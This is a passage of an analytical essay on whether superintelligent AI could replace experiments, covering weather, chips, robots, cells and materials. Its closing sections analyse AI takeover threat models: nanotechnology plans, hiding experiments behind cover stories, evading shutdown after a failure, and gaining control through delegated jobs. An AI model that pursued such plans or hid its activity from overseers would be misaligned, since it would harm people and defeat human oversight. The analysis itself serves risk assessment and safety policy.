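where Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can accept. For weather, an error of that size might be the difference between two days chosen at random, which is where errors eventually stop growing, as *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) explains.

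Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times more accurate would then add about 20 days to the forecast, because errors take about ten doublings to grow 1,000-fold. Measurements a million times more accurate would add about 40 days. Even so, a forecaster who could keep improving the measurements could in theory predict the weather as far ahead as anyone liked.

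The real atmosphere seems to be worse than this. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) notes that in early computer models, errors in large weather systems doubled in about five days, but errors in smaller structures such as thunderstorms double within minutes. Small errors also spread to larger and larger systems. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* shows how this can set a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Under a standard assumption about turbulence, each time the size of a disturbance halves, the time it takes to upset something twice as large shrinks by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

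Suppose an error takes two days to spread from weather systems 500 kilometres wide to those 1,000 kilometres wide, 1.26 days from 250 to 500 kilometres, 0.79 days from 125 to 250, and so on. Even an error that started out infinitely small would then reach the 1,000-kilometre systems in only 5.4 days. If instruments already recorded everything down to one kilometre, recording everything smaller perfectly would extend the forecast by little more than an hour. If errors do spread this way, more intelligence would not change this limit.

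Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted vary. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists published limits from seven to 15 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes them, reporting that a machine-learned weather model produced useful forecasts for at least 33 days when its starting conditions were adjusted to improve the forecasts.

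However, these were forecasts of weather that had already happened, and the researchers used the outcome to find the right starting conditions. They showed that such conditions exist, but not that anyone could measure them in time. The model used in the 33-day forecasts may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that a leading machine-learned weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that physics-based models show, and the model used in these forecasts may have the same flaw.

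AI has improved forecasts well inside the limit. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day's warning of a cyclone. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) usually starts a forecast by combining observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system that skips this step and predicts directly from observations. Its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes the experimental machine-learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead that the centre introduced in December 2026. Forecasts that far ahead are useful mainly for averages, such as whether a week is likely to be warmer than usual.

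Averages are often enough for a planner. A bridge's designer must know how strong the wind may get in a century, but not on which day it will peak. An aircraft can cross turbulent air that nobody could have predicted, because the autopilot measures each disturbance and corrects for it. Chaos seriously hinders only plans that depend on a precise, distant event and can't be adjusted along the way, and a competent planner would try to avoid such plans.

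### Facts that nobody has supplied

Even a perfect calculation gives the wrong answer if it describes the wrong object. titotal points out that nobody can calculate the exact band gap of "a block of silicon" without knowing its temperature and what else is in it. At room temperature, one phosphorus atom per billion silicon atoms gives the crystal about 5,000 times as many free electrons as pure silicon has. Someone who knew every law of physics but not the amount of phosphorus would badly misjudge how well the block conducts electricity.

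Published data have the same problem. Nagai and colleagues picked 50 more compounds at random from a collection of measured band gaps and completed calculations for 49. They concluded that 15 of the 49 measurements were unreliable. In each case, the sample probably had a different crystal form or composition, or had defects, or somebody had copied the number incorrectly. An AI that learned from the collection without checking it would learn these mistakes too.

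Sometimes the missing fact is easy to supply. The atoms in halide perovskites, which are promising materials for solar cells, move around a lot at room temperature. When Nagai and colleagues calculated the band gaps as if the atoms sat still in a perfectly regular crystal, the results were 0.5 to 1.1 electronvolts too low. When they simulated the motion and averaged over many snapshots, the results for 11 such materials differed from experiment by only 0.05 electronvolts on average, though the method's uncertainty is larger than that, so some luck was probably involved. They needed only the temperature and enough computing power.

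Other facts can't be worked out from anything the AI has seen. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must then guess the employee's password on the first try. If the password is ten random letters and digits, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possibilities, and the conversation contains no information about which one is right, so a superintelligence would have the same chance as a child. People often choose weaker passwords, but even knowing that the password is the name of the employee's first cat may not help if a stranger named the cat before the employee's family adopted it.

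The usual remedy for missing information is to get it or arrange not to need it. Chipmakers purify silicon and then add a known amount of phosphorus, so they don't have to predict the behaviour of whatever they dig up. Someone who can't guess a password can ask for it or look for a security flaw that gets around it. These remedies require some contact with the world, but that may be a single measurement rather than an experiment that takes months.

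### Simulated people

Predicting people involves all of these difficulties. Nobody can calculate a brain electron by electron, and what a person says this afternoon may depend on an argument this morning that nobody else heard. Researchers have tried a method that takes less computation, in which a language model answers as if it were a particular person or a member of some group.

In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered a long social survey in that person's place. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and sometimes changed their answers. The models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own, so if someone repeated 80 of 100 answers, the model would get about 68 right. Models that received only a few facts, such as the person's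 age and politics, scored about 71%. The interviews therefore closed roughly half of the gap between that score and people's consistency with themselves, which suggests that a model can learn a lot about someone from two hours of interview, and that it needs this information to predict their answers well.

Models can also predict the results of experiments. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, most of which tested whether reading something changed people's answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. For unpublished studies that it could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. However, GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. Survey experiments are also a favourable test because both the treatment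 and the response consist of words, and predicting whether people will change what they do is a further step.

Individuals are harder to predict than groups. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) created "digital twins" of people who had each answered about 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. This is compatible with Park's much higher figure, because a model can match many people's answers just by giving the most common one. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will be right 70% of the time but can't identify who will answer no.

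James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found a related problem when they had ChatGPT imitate respondents to an American election survey. Its average opinions of various groups were close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little. Nearly half of the statistical relationships in the simulated data, such as how opinions changed with age, differed significantly from those in the real survey. Slightly rewording the instructions changed the results, as did repeating them unchanged a few months later. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and may make fewer of these errors, but even a better model would lack information about recent events in a person's life, such as an argument that morning.

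A planner often doesn't need to know what any one person will do. If 2% of people who hear a sales pitch buy the product, a company that needs one buyer has a better than 99% chance of finding one by approaching 300 people. It can also change the pitch after hearing the first few replies. Some behaviour is very dependable, such as drivers stopping at red lights, so a planner can rely on that and avoid plans that depend on one person's mood. Simulated people are probably least useful when the situation is new, such as the launch of a product unlike any on the market. By Hayek's argument, even the real people may not know what they would do until they have to choose.

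## How well designs and skills made in simulation work in reality

For decades, engineers have simulated things before building them, so there is plenty of evidence about how often the results work in reality. A robot that never falls over in simulation may fall over on a wet floor, and a material that looks stable on a computer may never form in a furnace. Researchers call this loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*. It tends to be smallest where people know the physics well or have already measured many similar cases. But even a good simulator doesn't guarantee that a complicated design will work the first time.

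### Computer chips

Digital chips are among the easiest physical products to simulate. Their designers write down exactly what each circuit should do with ones and zeros, and a computer can follow these rules without approximation. Separate simulations predict how fast signals travel and how much power the chip uses, using formulas that the factory has fitted to measurements of transistors it has already made.

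Yet most chips need more than one attempt. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), by the chip design software company Siemens EDA, found that only 5% of survey respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes the company's Harry Foster as saying that the figure was historically around 30%. But Siemens changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, so figures from before 2024 aren't directly comparable with later ones. The fall since 2024 may partly reflect who answered, because many of the 320 respondents working on custom chips were designing processors and AI chips.

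Siemens EDA reports that checking takes up roughly half of project time. The success rate is still low because nobody can check everything. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Simulation can also be very slow. If a simulator gets through 1,000 clock cycles a second and the real chip runs at two billion, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes 23 days.

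Engineers can speed up simulation with special hardware, and they can sometimes prove that a circuit is correct for every input. But Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail even when each circuit is correct, the proofs succeed and the software starts up on an emulated chip. The failure appears only when the hardware and software work together under real conditions, and the cause is sometimes an unstated assumption.

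A superintelligence could probably do much better here without new data, because errors in a chip's logic are still a major cause of failed first versions, and the design already contains everything needed to find them. Finding faults in power or timing may depend more on measurements. Claude's three devices avoided the problem by using chips that manufacturers had already corrected.

### Nuclear stockpiles

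The United States has relied on simulation for more than thirty years to maintain its nuclear weapons. It carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. In the mid-1990s, the government set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program to judge, without nuclear tests, whether the weapons were still safe and reliable. Engineers take some of the weapons apart each year to look for signs of ageing, and use supercomputers to simulate what any changes would do. The directors of three national laboratories then report on whether a new test is necessary, and for decades they have said it isn't.

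The program started with a lot of real data. Scientists can check their simulations against records of the old tests. They also still run experiments with powerful X-ray machines and lasers, as well as underground experiments in Nevada that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

In some of these experiments, the laboratories studied plutonium samples that aged faster than normal, because nobody knew how decades of ageing would affect the metal. In 2006, independent reviewers agreed that the plutonium in most weapon types should last at least 100 years. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this kind of shortcut, in which a faster test replaces a slow one.

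However, nobody knows how often the program's simulations are right about a whole weapon, because nobody has run the tests needed to find out. The program also mostly maintains designs that had already passed such tests. The program is good evidence that simulation can help people maintain something they understand well, but weak evidence that simulation could replace testing for something new.

Fusion research at one of the same laboratories shows that simulations can be wrong about something new. The National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses a giant laser to heat and squeeze hydrogen in tiny capsules until it fuses. Simulations suggested that it could reach ignition, a self-heating fusion reaction, by 2012, but the experiments fell far short. Researchers needed another ten years of experiments and improvements to the laser, the capsules and the simulations.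 In December 2022, a capsule released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules the laser had delivered.

Before that experiment, a team at Livermore had estimated the chance of ignition at over 70%. They combined simulations with the results of earlier experiments, which let them correct for the simulations' past errors. By then the simulators were useful for choosing the next experiment, although they had been badly wrong about the result a decade earlier.

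### Robots that walk and robots that handle things

A robot can practise in simulation for years without breaking anything, but it may learn to rely on a quirk of the simulator. Developers usually address this with *domain randomisation*, which means changing the simulator at random as the robot practises, so that the floor is sometimes slippery, the motors are sometimes weak and the camera image sometimes has strange colours. A robot that learns to cope with all these variations will probably cope with the real world too, because the real world is like one more variation.

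One of the simulated variations has to be nearly right, just as one of the ten guesses about the world has to be for Yudkowsky and Soares's device to work. If no cable in the simulator stretches, varying the friction won't prepare a robot for a cable that does.

In 2018, OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robotic hand to turn a block until it matched a picture. The training simulated about 100 years of practice. In the real world, the hand typically completed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A version trained without randomisation typically completed none.

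The following year, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand only had to turn them. It succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed a moderate number of turns, but in only 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible. Dropping the cube ended the attempt, so there were many chances for a small error to ruin it.

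Simulation has worked much better for walking. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. Their simulator handled the physics of rigid bodies well but was poor at predicting how the robot's motors would respond, so they recorded the real motors for less than four minutes and trained a small network to imitate them. With a controller trained in the improved simulator, the real robot ran 25% faster than its previous record.

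A year later, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal in simulation, using only hard ground. It then walked through real mud, snow and thick undergrowth. So a few minutes of the right measurements can be enough when people already know most of the physics.

Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects because a walking robot touches the ground at only a few points, and if one foot slips, the robot can usually recover with the next step. When a hand picks up a plate, success can depend on how wet the plate is and exactly where each finger touches it. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses how little real-world data robots have about handling objects.

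Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that robots have about 100,000 years less data than language models. According to NYU's *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the figure comes from converting the words and images used to train large models into time. As a rough check, someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years, which is in the right range for a large model's training text.

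Robot data is scarce by comparison. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in a year. That is about 11 years of experience, so closing the gap at that rate would take almost 9,000 years.

Roboticists disagree about how much more data would help, and the journal that published Goldberg's editorial also printed a debate on whether data will solve robotics at all. The gap partly reflects how inefficiently today's systems learn, since children learn to handle cups and spoons within a few years. More simulation alone may not close it. OpenAI's robot hand had 13,000 years of simulated practice in 2019, and a company could now generate 100,000 years, but the extra practice won't teach a robot how real fingers slip if the simulated ones slip differently.

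Goldberg proposes using ordinary engineering to build robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work for customers, according to the NYU page. This is close to Reed's view that practice has to happen in the real economy. Goldberg is also chief scientist of Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest in the answer.

Robots were still unreliable at general-purpose handling in 2026. Meta's RoboJEPA, for example, failed most of its attempts to move an object from one place to another. A robot built for one job in a warehouse can be much more dependable, because its developers can collect data on that job and arrange the warehouse to suit it.

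### Cells

Nobody has a set of equations that predicts what a living cell will do, so models of cells have to be trained mostly on experimental data. In a typical experiment, biologists turn one gene up or down and measure how active thousands of other genes become. A good enough model would let them simulate changing each gene and test only the most promising changes in the laboratory.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. One test was to predict what happens when biologists turn up two genes at once. The simple rule adds the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If genes A and B each double the activity of a third gene, the rule predicts that together they will quadruple it.

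All the models had larger errors than this rule. The rule can't predict cases where two genes together do something that their separate effects don't suggest, but in those cases the models did no better than predicting that nothing would change.

Another test was to predict the effect of changing a gene when the training data included no changes to that gene. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat always predicting the average of the effects already measured. The best method was a simple linear model first fitted to data from the same kind of experiment in another cell type. Training on data from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little, which fits the difference between observing cells and intervening on them.

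Other researchers disputed the result. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites a 2025 reply titled "Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics". The choice of measure matters a lot. If turning down a gene affects 30 of 10,000 others, a model that always predicts no change will be correct for 99.7% of them but give a biologist no useful information.

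*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. On most datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was above 0.95 and differed little between methods, so measures of how much each gene *changed* were more informative. One deep-learning method, PerturbNet, was particularly good at finding which genes a perturbation affected, but no method consistently generalized to new cell types. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that it is still unclear whether large models beat simple rules.

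The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest to test how well models predict what happens when cells are disturbed. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reported that models in the first contest did not yet consistently beat simple rules on every measure. The second contest was harder, because entrants had to make predictions for types of cell for which Arc gave them only measurements of the undisturbed cells (*The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026).

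According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the five best teams in the Arc virtual cell competition all began with the measured effects of the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them for the new cells. They could do this because earlier experiments had covered at least 298 of the 300 genes in the final test. The winner, the gene-sequencing company Illumina (2026), credits its win to its own very large collection of such experiments. Two independent researchers came second by carefully combining 222 public datasets from 128 studies.

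The models were best at predicting what different cells have in common. When biologists turned down the same gene in different types of cell, the real effects had a similarity of 0.55. The ten leading models in an earlier round predicted effects with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. In that round, Illumina's model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly, but usually only 22 to 44 did. DeepTech深科技 reports that David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to what biologists could learn from a real measurement in another type of cell.

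A week after that article, Google DeepMind and its partners published a better result. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 564 million measurements of single cells and then on the effects of 15,905 interventions. It captured 49% of what a perfect model could on one measure of which genes change, compared with 33% for a simple average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The model had to learn how each type of cell differs from the average, so it couldn't score well by repeating the average.

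The team then used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to kill. Some worked in laboratory tests, including on cells in a dish, though the effects varied between cancer cell lines. A model can therefore be wrong about half of what matters and still save a lot of laboratory work. But someone who needed to know what a compound would do in a particular patient would still have to test it.

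More measurements clearly help. In *VCBench* (2026), all nine models were better at predicting the effects of changing two genes when more of those genes had appeared in their training data. Better reasoning might help too. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tests a method that predicts the effect of changing a gene by averaging the measured effects of similar changes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the real effects. The correlation rose to 0.59 when the researchers chose the most similar changes using the real effect, which would be unknown in practice.

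So the existing measurements contained much more useful information than the method could find. A superintelligence might find more of it by understanding which genes do similar jobs, but it might not reach 0.59 because it wouldn't have the right answer to guide its choice.

### Proteins, materials and automated laboratories

Du points out in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that AI's best-known successes in science built on existing theory and data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades, and from comparisons of related proteins in different species. AI weather models learned from decades of global observations. For new materials, researchers could generate training data with density functional theory.

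This groundwork lets researchers design some proteins with very few tests. In 2025, Chai Discovery used an AI model to design antibodies for 52 targets and tested no more than 20 designs for each. It found at least one antibody that attached for half of the targets, and about 16% of all the designs attached to their targets. Earlier computer methods usually had a much lower success rate, though attaching to a target is only the first step towards a medicine.

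Materials are harder to judge, because a material that looks stable in a calculation may be difficult to make. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, though Du describes them as discoveries. When DeepMind published the predictions in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

The same month, researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, after trying about 350 recipes. Outside chemists who checked the results argued that none of the materials was new. The calculations were based on each kind of atom having its own fixed place in the crystal. In many of the real samples, different atoms probably shared the same places, and chemists already knew those disordered materials. The robots had made something in most cases, but identifying it was difficult.

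When a simulator isn't good enough, an AI can choose experiments for robots to carry out. In 2025, MIT researchers used a system called CRESt to look for a cheaper catalyst for a type of fuel cell. It tried more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 electrical tests over three months. The best catalyst contained eight elements and produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt chose experiments using published papers as well as its own results, but it still needed thousands of physical tests to improve one material.

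In early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells, a common research technique. GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous best method. The laboratory could run thousands of tests at once, so this took only six rounds of experiments, and GPT-5 had beaten the previous best after three.

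Whether any of this counts as autonomous discovery is disputed. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that AI is already a useful collaborator. But they point out that in the best-known cases, people still chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. They don't think larger models or better tools would be enough to change this.

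One of their reasons is that published papers leave out much of what laboratories know. Chemists learn which recipes need an unwritten adjustment and which promising materials several groups have quietly given up on. Failed experiments rarely appear in print, though they can be useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model partly on failed attempts recorded in old laboratory notebooks. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

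Another reason is that AI models tend to have similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and got similar answers. They blame training that rewards models for answers people like, and worry that a model trained this way would reject a result that contradicted accepted theory. Their example is the chemist Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern that crystallographers thought impossible and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. But many human scientists also rejected Shechtman's result for years, so the example doesn't show that an AI would do worse.

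Some of these problems may be easier to fix than Bisht and colleagues suggest. They cite a study that found that differences in agents' success were due far more to the underlying model than to the software around it. They take this to mean that better software won't be enough, but it also suggests that better models might help a lot. A superintelligence would presumably be much less likely to repeat the consensus just because people like to hear it.

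The slowness of physical tests is harder to get around. Bisht and colleagues note that calculating whether a new battery material is stable takes hours and gives only a rough answer, while making the material can take months. They recommend using simulations to check an AI's work during training, which would be much faster. But an AI trained this way could learn the simulator's mistakes.

Automated laboratories could supply some of the missing records. A robot can automatically log every failed batch, along with the temperature, the supplier and the exact timing. If a company kept such records for a few years, it could train its simulators on thousands of failures that no journal would have published.

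## Whether a catastrophe would need experiments first

A company can learn from thousands of failed batches, but an AI that was secretly trying to take power might not survive one failure, because people could notice the failure and shut the AI down. If its plan depended on new physical technology, that technology would have to work with very little testing beforehand. People disagree about whether any AI could manage this, and about whether a hostile AI would need new technology.

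The best-known example is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI with internet access designs nanotechnology (machines built with molecular precision) and gets people who don't know what they are making to produce the first parts. It then uses the technology to kill everyone before anyone knows there is a conflict. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this well.

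Yudkowsky writes mostly about the developers' first try. He thinks they must get a dangerously capable AI right the first time, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. But in his scenario, the AI's own plan also has to work the first time, or nearly so.

### Decades of trial and error

In *Contra EY* (2022), Nikita Sokolsky objects that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes an AI could skip the trial and error that human inventors need. Famous cases of fast engineering don't show that it could, because they relied on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but people had been building aeroplanes for four decades by then. New kinds of technology took much longer. By Sokolsky's count, aeroplanes took 27 years to reach mass production, and messenger RNA vaccines took 36.

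An AI could think much faster than these inventors, but until it had machines of its own, it would need people to do its laboratory work and keep its computers running. Making even a pencil takes loggers, miners, railways, ships and power stations, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon run out of parts and electricity. Sokolsky expects an AI to need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

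The argument about dependence is better than the 30-year estimate. As a commenter on *Contra EY* points out, some of the historical gaps include long periods when hardly anyone was working on the problem, and other gaps are too long. Factories built tens of thousands of aeroplanes during the First World War, within 15 years of the first powered flight. Sokolsky also counts 40 years for the atomic bomb by starting from Einstein's theory of relativity, but scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. A secret plan might also need only a few working machines rather than mass production.

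Yudkowsky says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2. Sokolsky replies that AlphaFold 2 predicted only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't show how proteins combine with other molecules. AlphaFold 3 can often predict these combinations, so it is risky to assume that today's limits will last. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has similar measurements of machines that don't exist yet.

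The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves must be possible, because algae are an example. Algae are good evidence that such machines can exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone could design a new kind without testing it, since evolution produced algae through an enormous number of trials.

### Five steps in a row

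titotal makes a related argument about prediction. Since an AI would usually have to approximate, a long plan would rely on one approximation after another. titotal divides Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps and asks whether an AI could carry out each one within a few tries, with almost no experiments. By titotal's guess, the AI could easily deceive the people it needed, and it could afford mistakes in one of the later steps. The other three look too hard to predict. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is impossible to compute in practice at above 99%.

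If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances. Five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a 50% chance each, they would all succeed only about 3% of the time. The total would be about 1% if two of the steps were certain and the other three had about a 22% chance each.

Yudkowsky had already criticised this kind of calculation. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains his criticism with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. A candidate who has passed four hard stages is probably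 stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chances for the last two should be higher.

The steps of an AI's plan could be linked in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI's simulations are very good. If they are, each step works 99% of the time, and if they aren't, each works 10% of the time. Any one step, considered alone, then has a 54.5% chance of working. Multiplying that chance across five steps gives about 5%, but the chance that all five work is about 48%, because good simulations would help with every step.

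In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger jefftk defends multiplying the probabilities of successive stages when each estimate assumes that the earlier stages succeeded and there is only one main route. Businesses use much the same method to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and it works fairly well. A hostile AI, though, might have several routes and might be able to retry a failed step.

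The AI's chance of success depends heavily on whether it can retry and how often people notice its failures. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of working, the AI completes all five 3% of the time with one try per step, and 51% of the time with up to three independent tries per step. If people notice half of its failures and shut it down whenever they do, the 51% falls to 12%.

Yudkowsky expects people to notice some failures. In *AGI Ruin*, he considers developers who want an AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by destroying the world's AI chips. They wouldn't get 1,000 failed tries at this, he writes, "because people will notice". He concludes that the AI would have to apply abilities learned in cheaper and safer practice to a task it had never done.

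Having other routes also helps. An AI with ten independent plans, each with a 3% chance of working, would have about a 26% chance that at least one would work, provided that a failure didn't stop it from trying the rest. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how this argument can mislead. If someone lists 20 plans and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance, the chance that at least one works comes to 64%. If the true chance for each is 0.1%, the chance that at least one works is only 2%.

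Another reply to titotal is that a limit on one method may not apply to another. If a molecule's behaviour is too hard to predict, a designer can look for one that is easier to predict. titotal accepts that a smart AI would look for alternatives, but objects to answering every refuted plan by saying that the AI would think of a better one. The objection is fair, because if that answer were always allowed, no evidence could count against a takeover. Still, titotal's estimate covers only one plan, and titotal doubts a real AI would choose it.

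### Plans that need no new technology

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks it is a mistake to focus on nanotechnology. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that before any AI can use nanotechnology to overpower people decisively, other AI systems will have either killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. He still considers it quite possible that AI systems will take power in an abrupt coup.

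An AI might not need to invent anything if people had already given it enough control. Companies and governments could come to rely on AI to run their computer systems, manage their money, direct their factories and advise their officials. If those AI systems had goals of their own and worked together, they could use these positions to take power. The computers and factories would already work, because people had tested them.

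Such a plan still needs information, but the AI could get much of it by doing its job. An AI that handles a company's purchasing learns who approves large payments and how quickly anyone questions a strange one. It needs no laboratory for this, and its employer wants it to learn. It can also change its plan as people react, whereas a machine that has to work the first time allows few corrections.

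People would still be hard to predict, so the AI's plan might collapse, as Reed saw weeks of planning do in a board game. The AI would also need people to run power stations and make chips. This gives it a reason not to kill them, but it could take control without killing them. The plan's success would depend less on how much the AI can infer from limited data than on how much control people have given it and whether they could take that control back.

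### Slow, visible or neither

A plan that needed no experiments would give people very little time to react. titotal thinks an AI that could work out Yudkowsky's scenario entirely in advance might carry it out in days or weeks. Any earlier warning would have to come from weaker AI systems. Yudkowsky doesn't expect those to reveal enough, because many of the problems he worries about would first appear in more capable systems.

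Christiano expects that before an AI can develop advanced nanotechnology, people will have seen another AI do something slightly less impressive. He reasons that AI companies keep training their systems to do impressive things, so training should weed out systems that hide what they can do. But he doubts that everyone would agree on what the earlier achievement meant, or that there would necessarily be a clear alarm.

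titotal thinks that if the AI did need experiments, each one would be a chance to catch it. The AI might have to rent a building, hire staff, invent a cover story and ship samples between laboratories. titotal therefore suggests that watching for experiments by AI systems could be an important safety measure. One of Sokolsky's commenters thinks the need for secrecy could slow an AI down a lot, but that an AI with people's cooperation could do research much faster than people do.

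Slow experiments aren't necessarily noticeable, though. Sokolsky imagines an AI that spends decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and then kills them. The people in his story have 30 years to act, but they approve the experiments because they see them as ordinary research. GPT-5 has already tested tens of thousands of mixtures in an automated laboratory, and nobody had reason to find this suspicious. People have also kept very large projects secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to develop the atomic bomb, and most of them didn't know what they were making, though a government was protecting the secret.

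An AI would have trouble completely hiding what its experiments were about. Testing batteries wouldn't tell it much about an unrelated machine, so it would have to work on the dangerous technology itself or something close to it. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a few fields and require a human expert to explain the purpose of each series of tests. These checks would help less if people also openly wanted the technology for good reasons, because the harmless and harmful projects might need the same tests.

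### Where to watch

Reed expects the important progress to happen in the economy, where outsiders can see it. He therefore thinks policy may overemphasize internal deployment, an AI company's use of its own models, often before release. According to Reed, the focus of industry safety frameworks shifted during 2024 and 2025 from whether a model could copy itself and adapt without help to whether AI could automate AI research.

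The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI could be dangerous before anyone outside the company that built it uses it. Christiano writes that if "incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems" were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future. (An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want.) On this view, regulators need to know what companies are running internally, because a public release would be too late a warning.

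Even if Reed's argument is correct, it isn't a good reason to give internal use much less attention. His argument is about superintelligence in nearly every field, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without being good at building ships. It might only need to be far better than people at software and persuasion. Reed agrees that software is the field where AI companies have the most suitable data, so AI could become dangerous there first.

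If an AI learned by working in thousands of firms, people would have more chances to notice bad behaviour, but the AI would also gain access to those firms' money, computers and factories. Reed's view is therefore a good reason to watch external use more closely, as well as internal use.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of this dispute is hard to settle because it is about "advanced technology" in general. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, suggests a more specific approach. It argues that people have studied closely how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how difficult particular technologies are to develop. For example, Cotra has predicted that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of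 light within a year or two. This prediction assumes that a shortage of capable workers is the main thing holding those technologies back.

Epoch proposes that researchers choose a technology and define it exactly, then specify the number of AI workers, how capable and fast they are, and which machines they can control. The researchers would then estimate how long those workers would take or what resources they would need, and see how the estimate changes under different assumptions.

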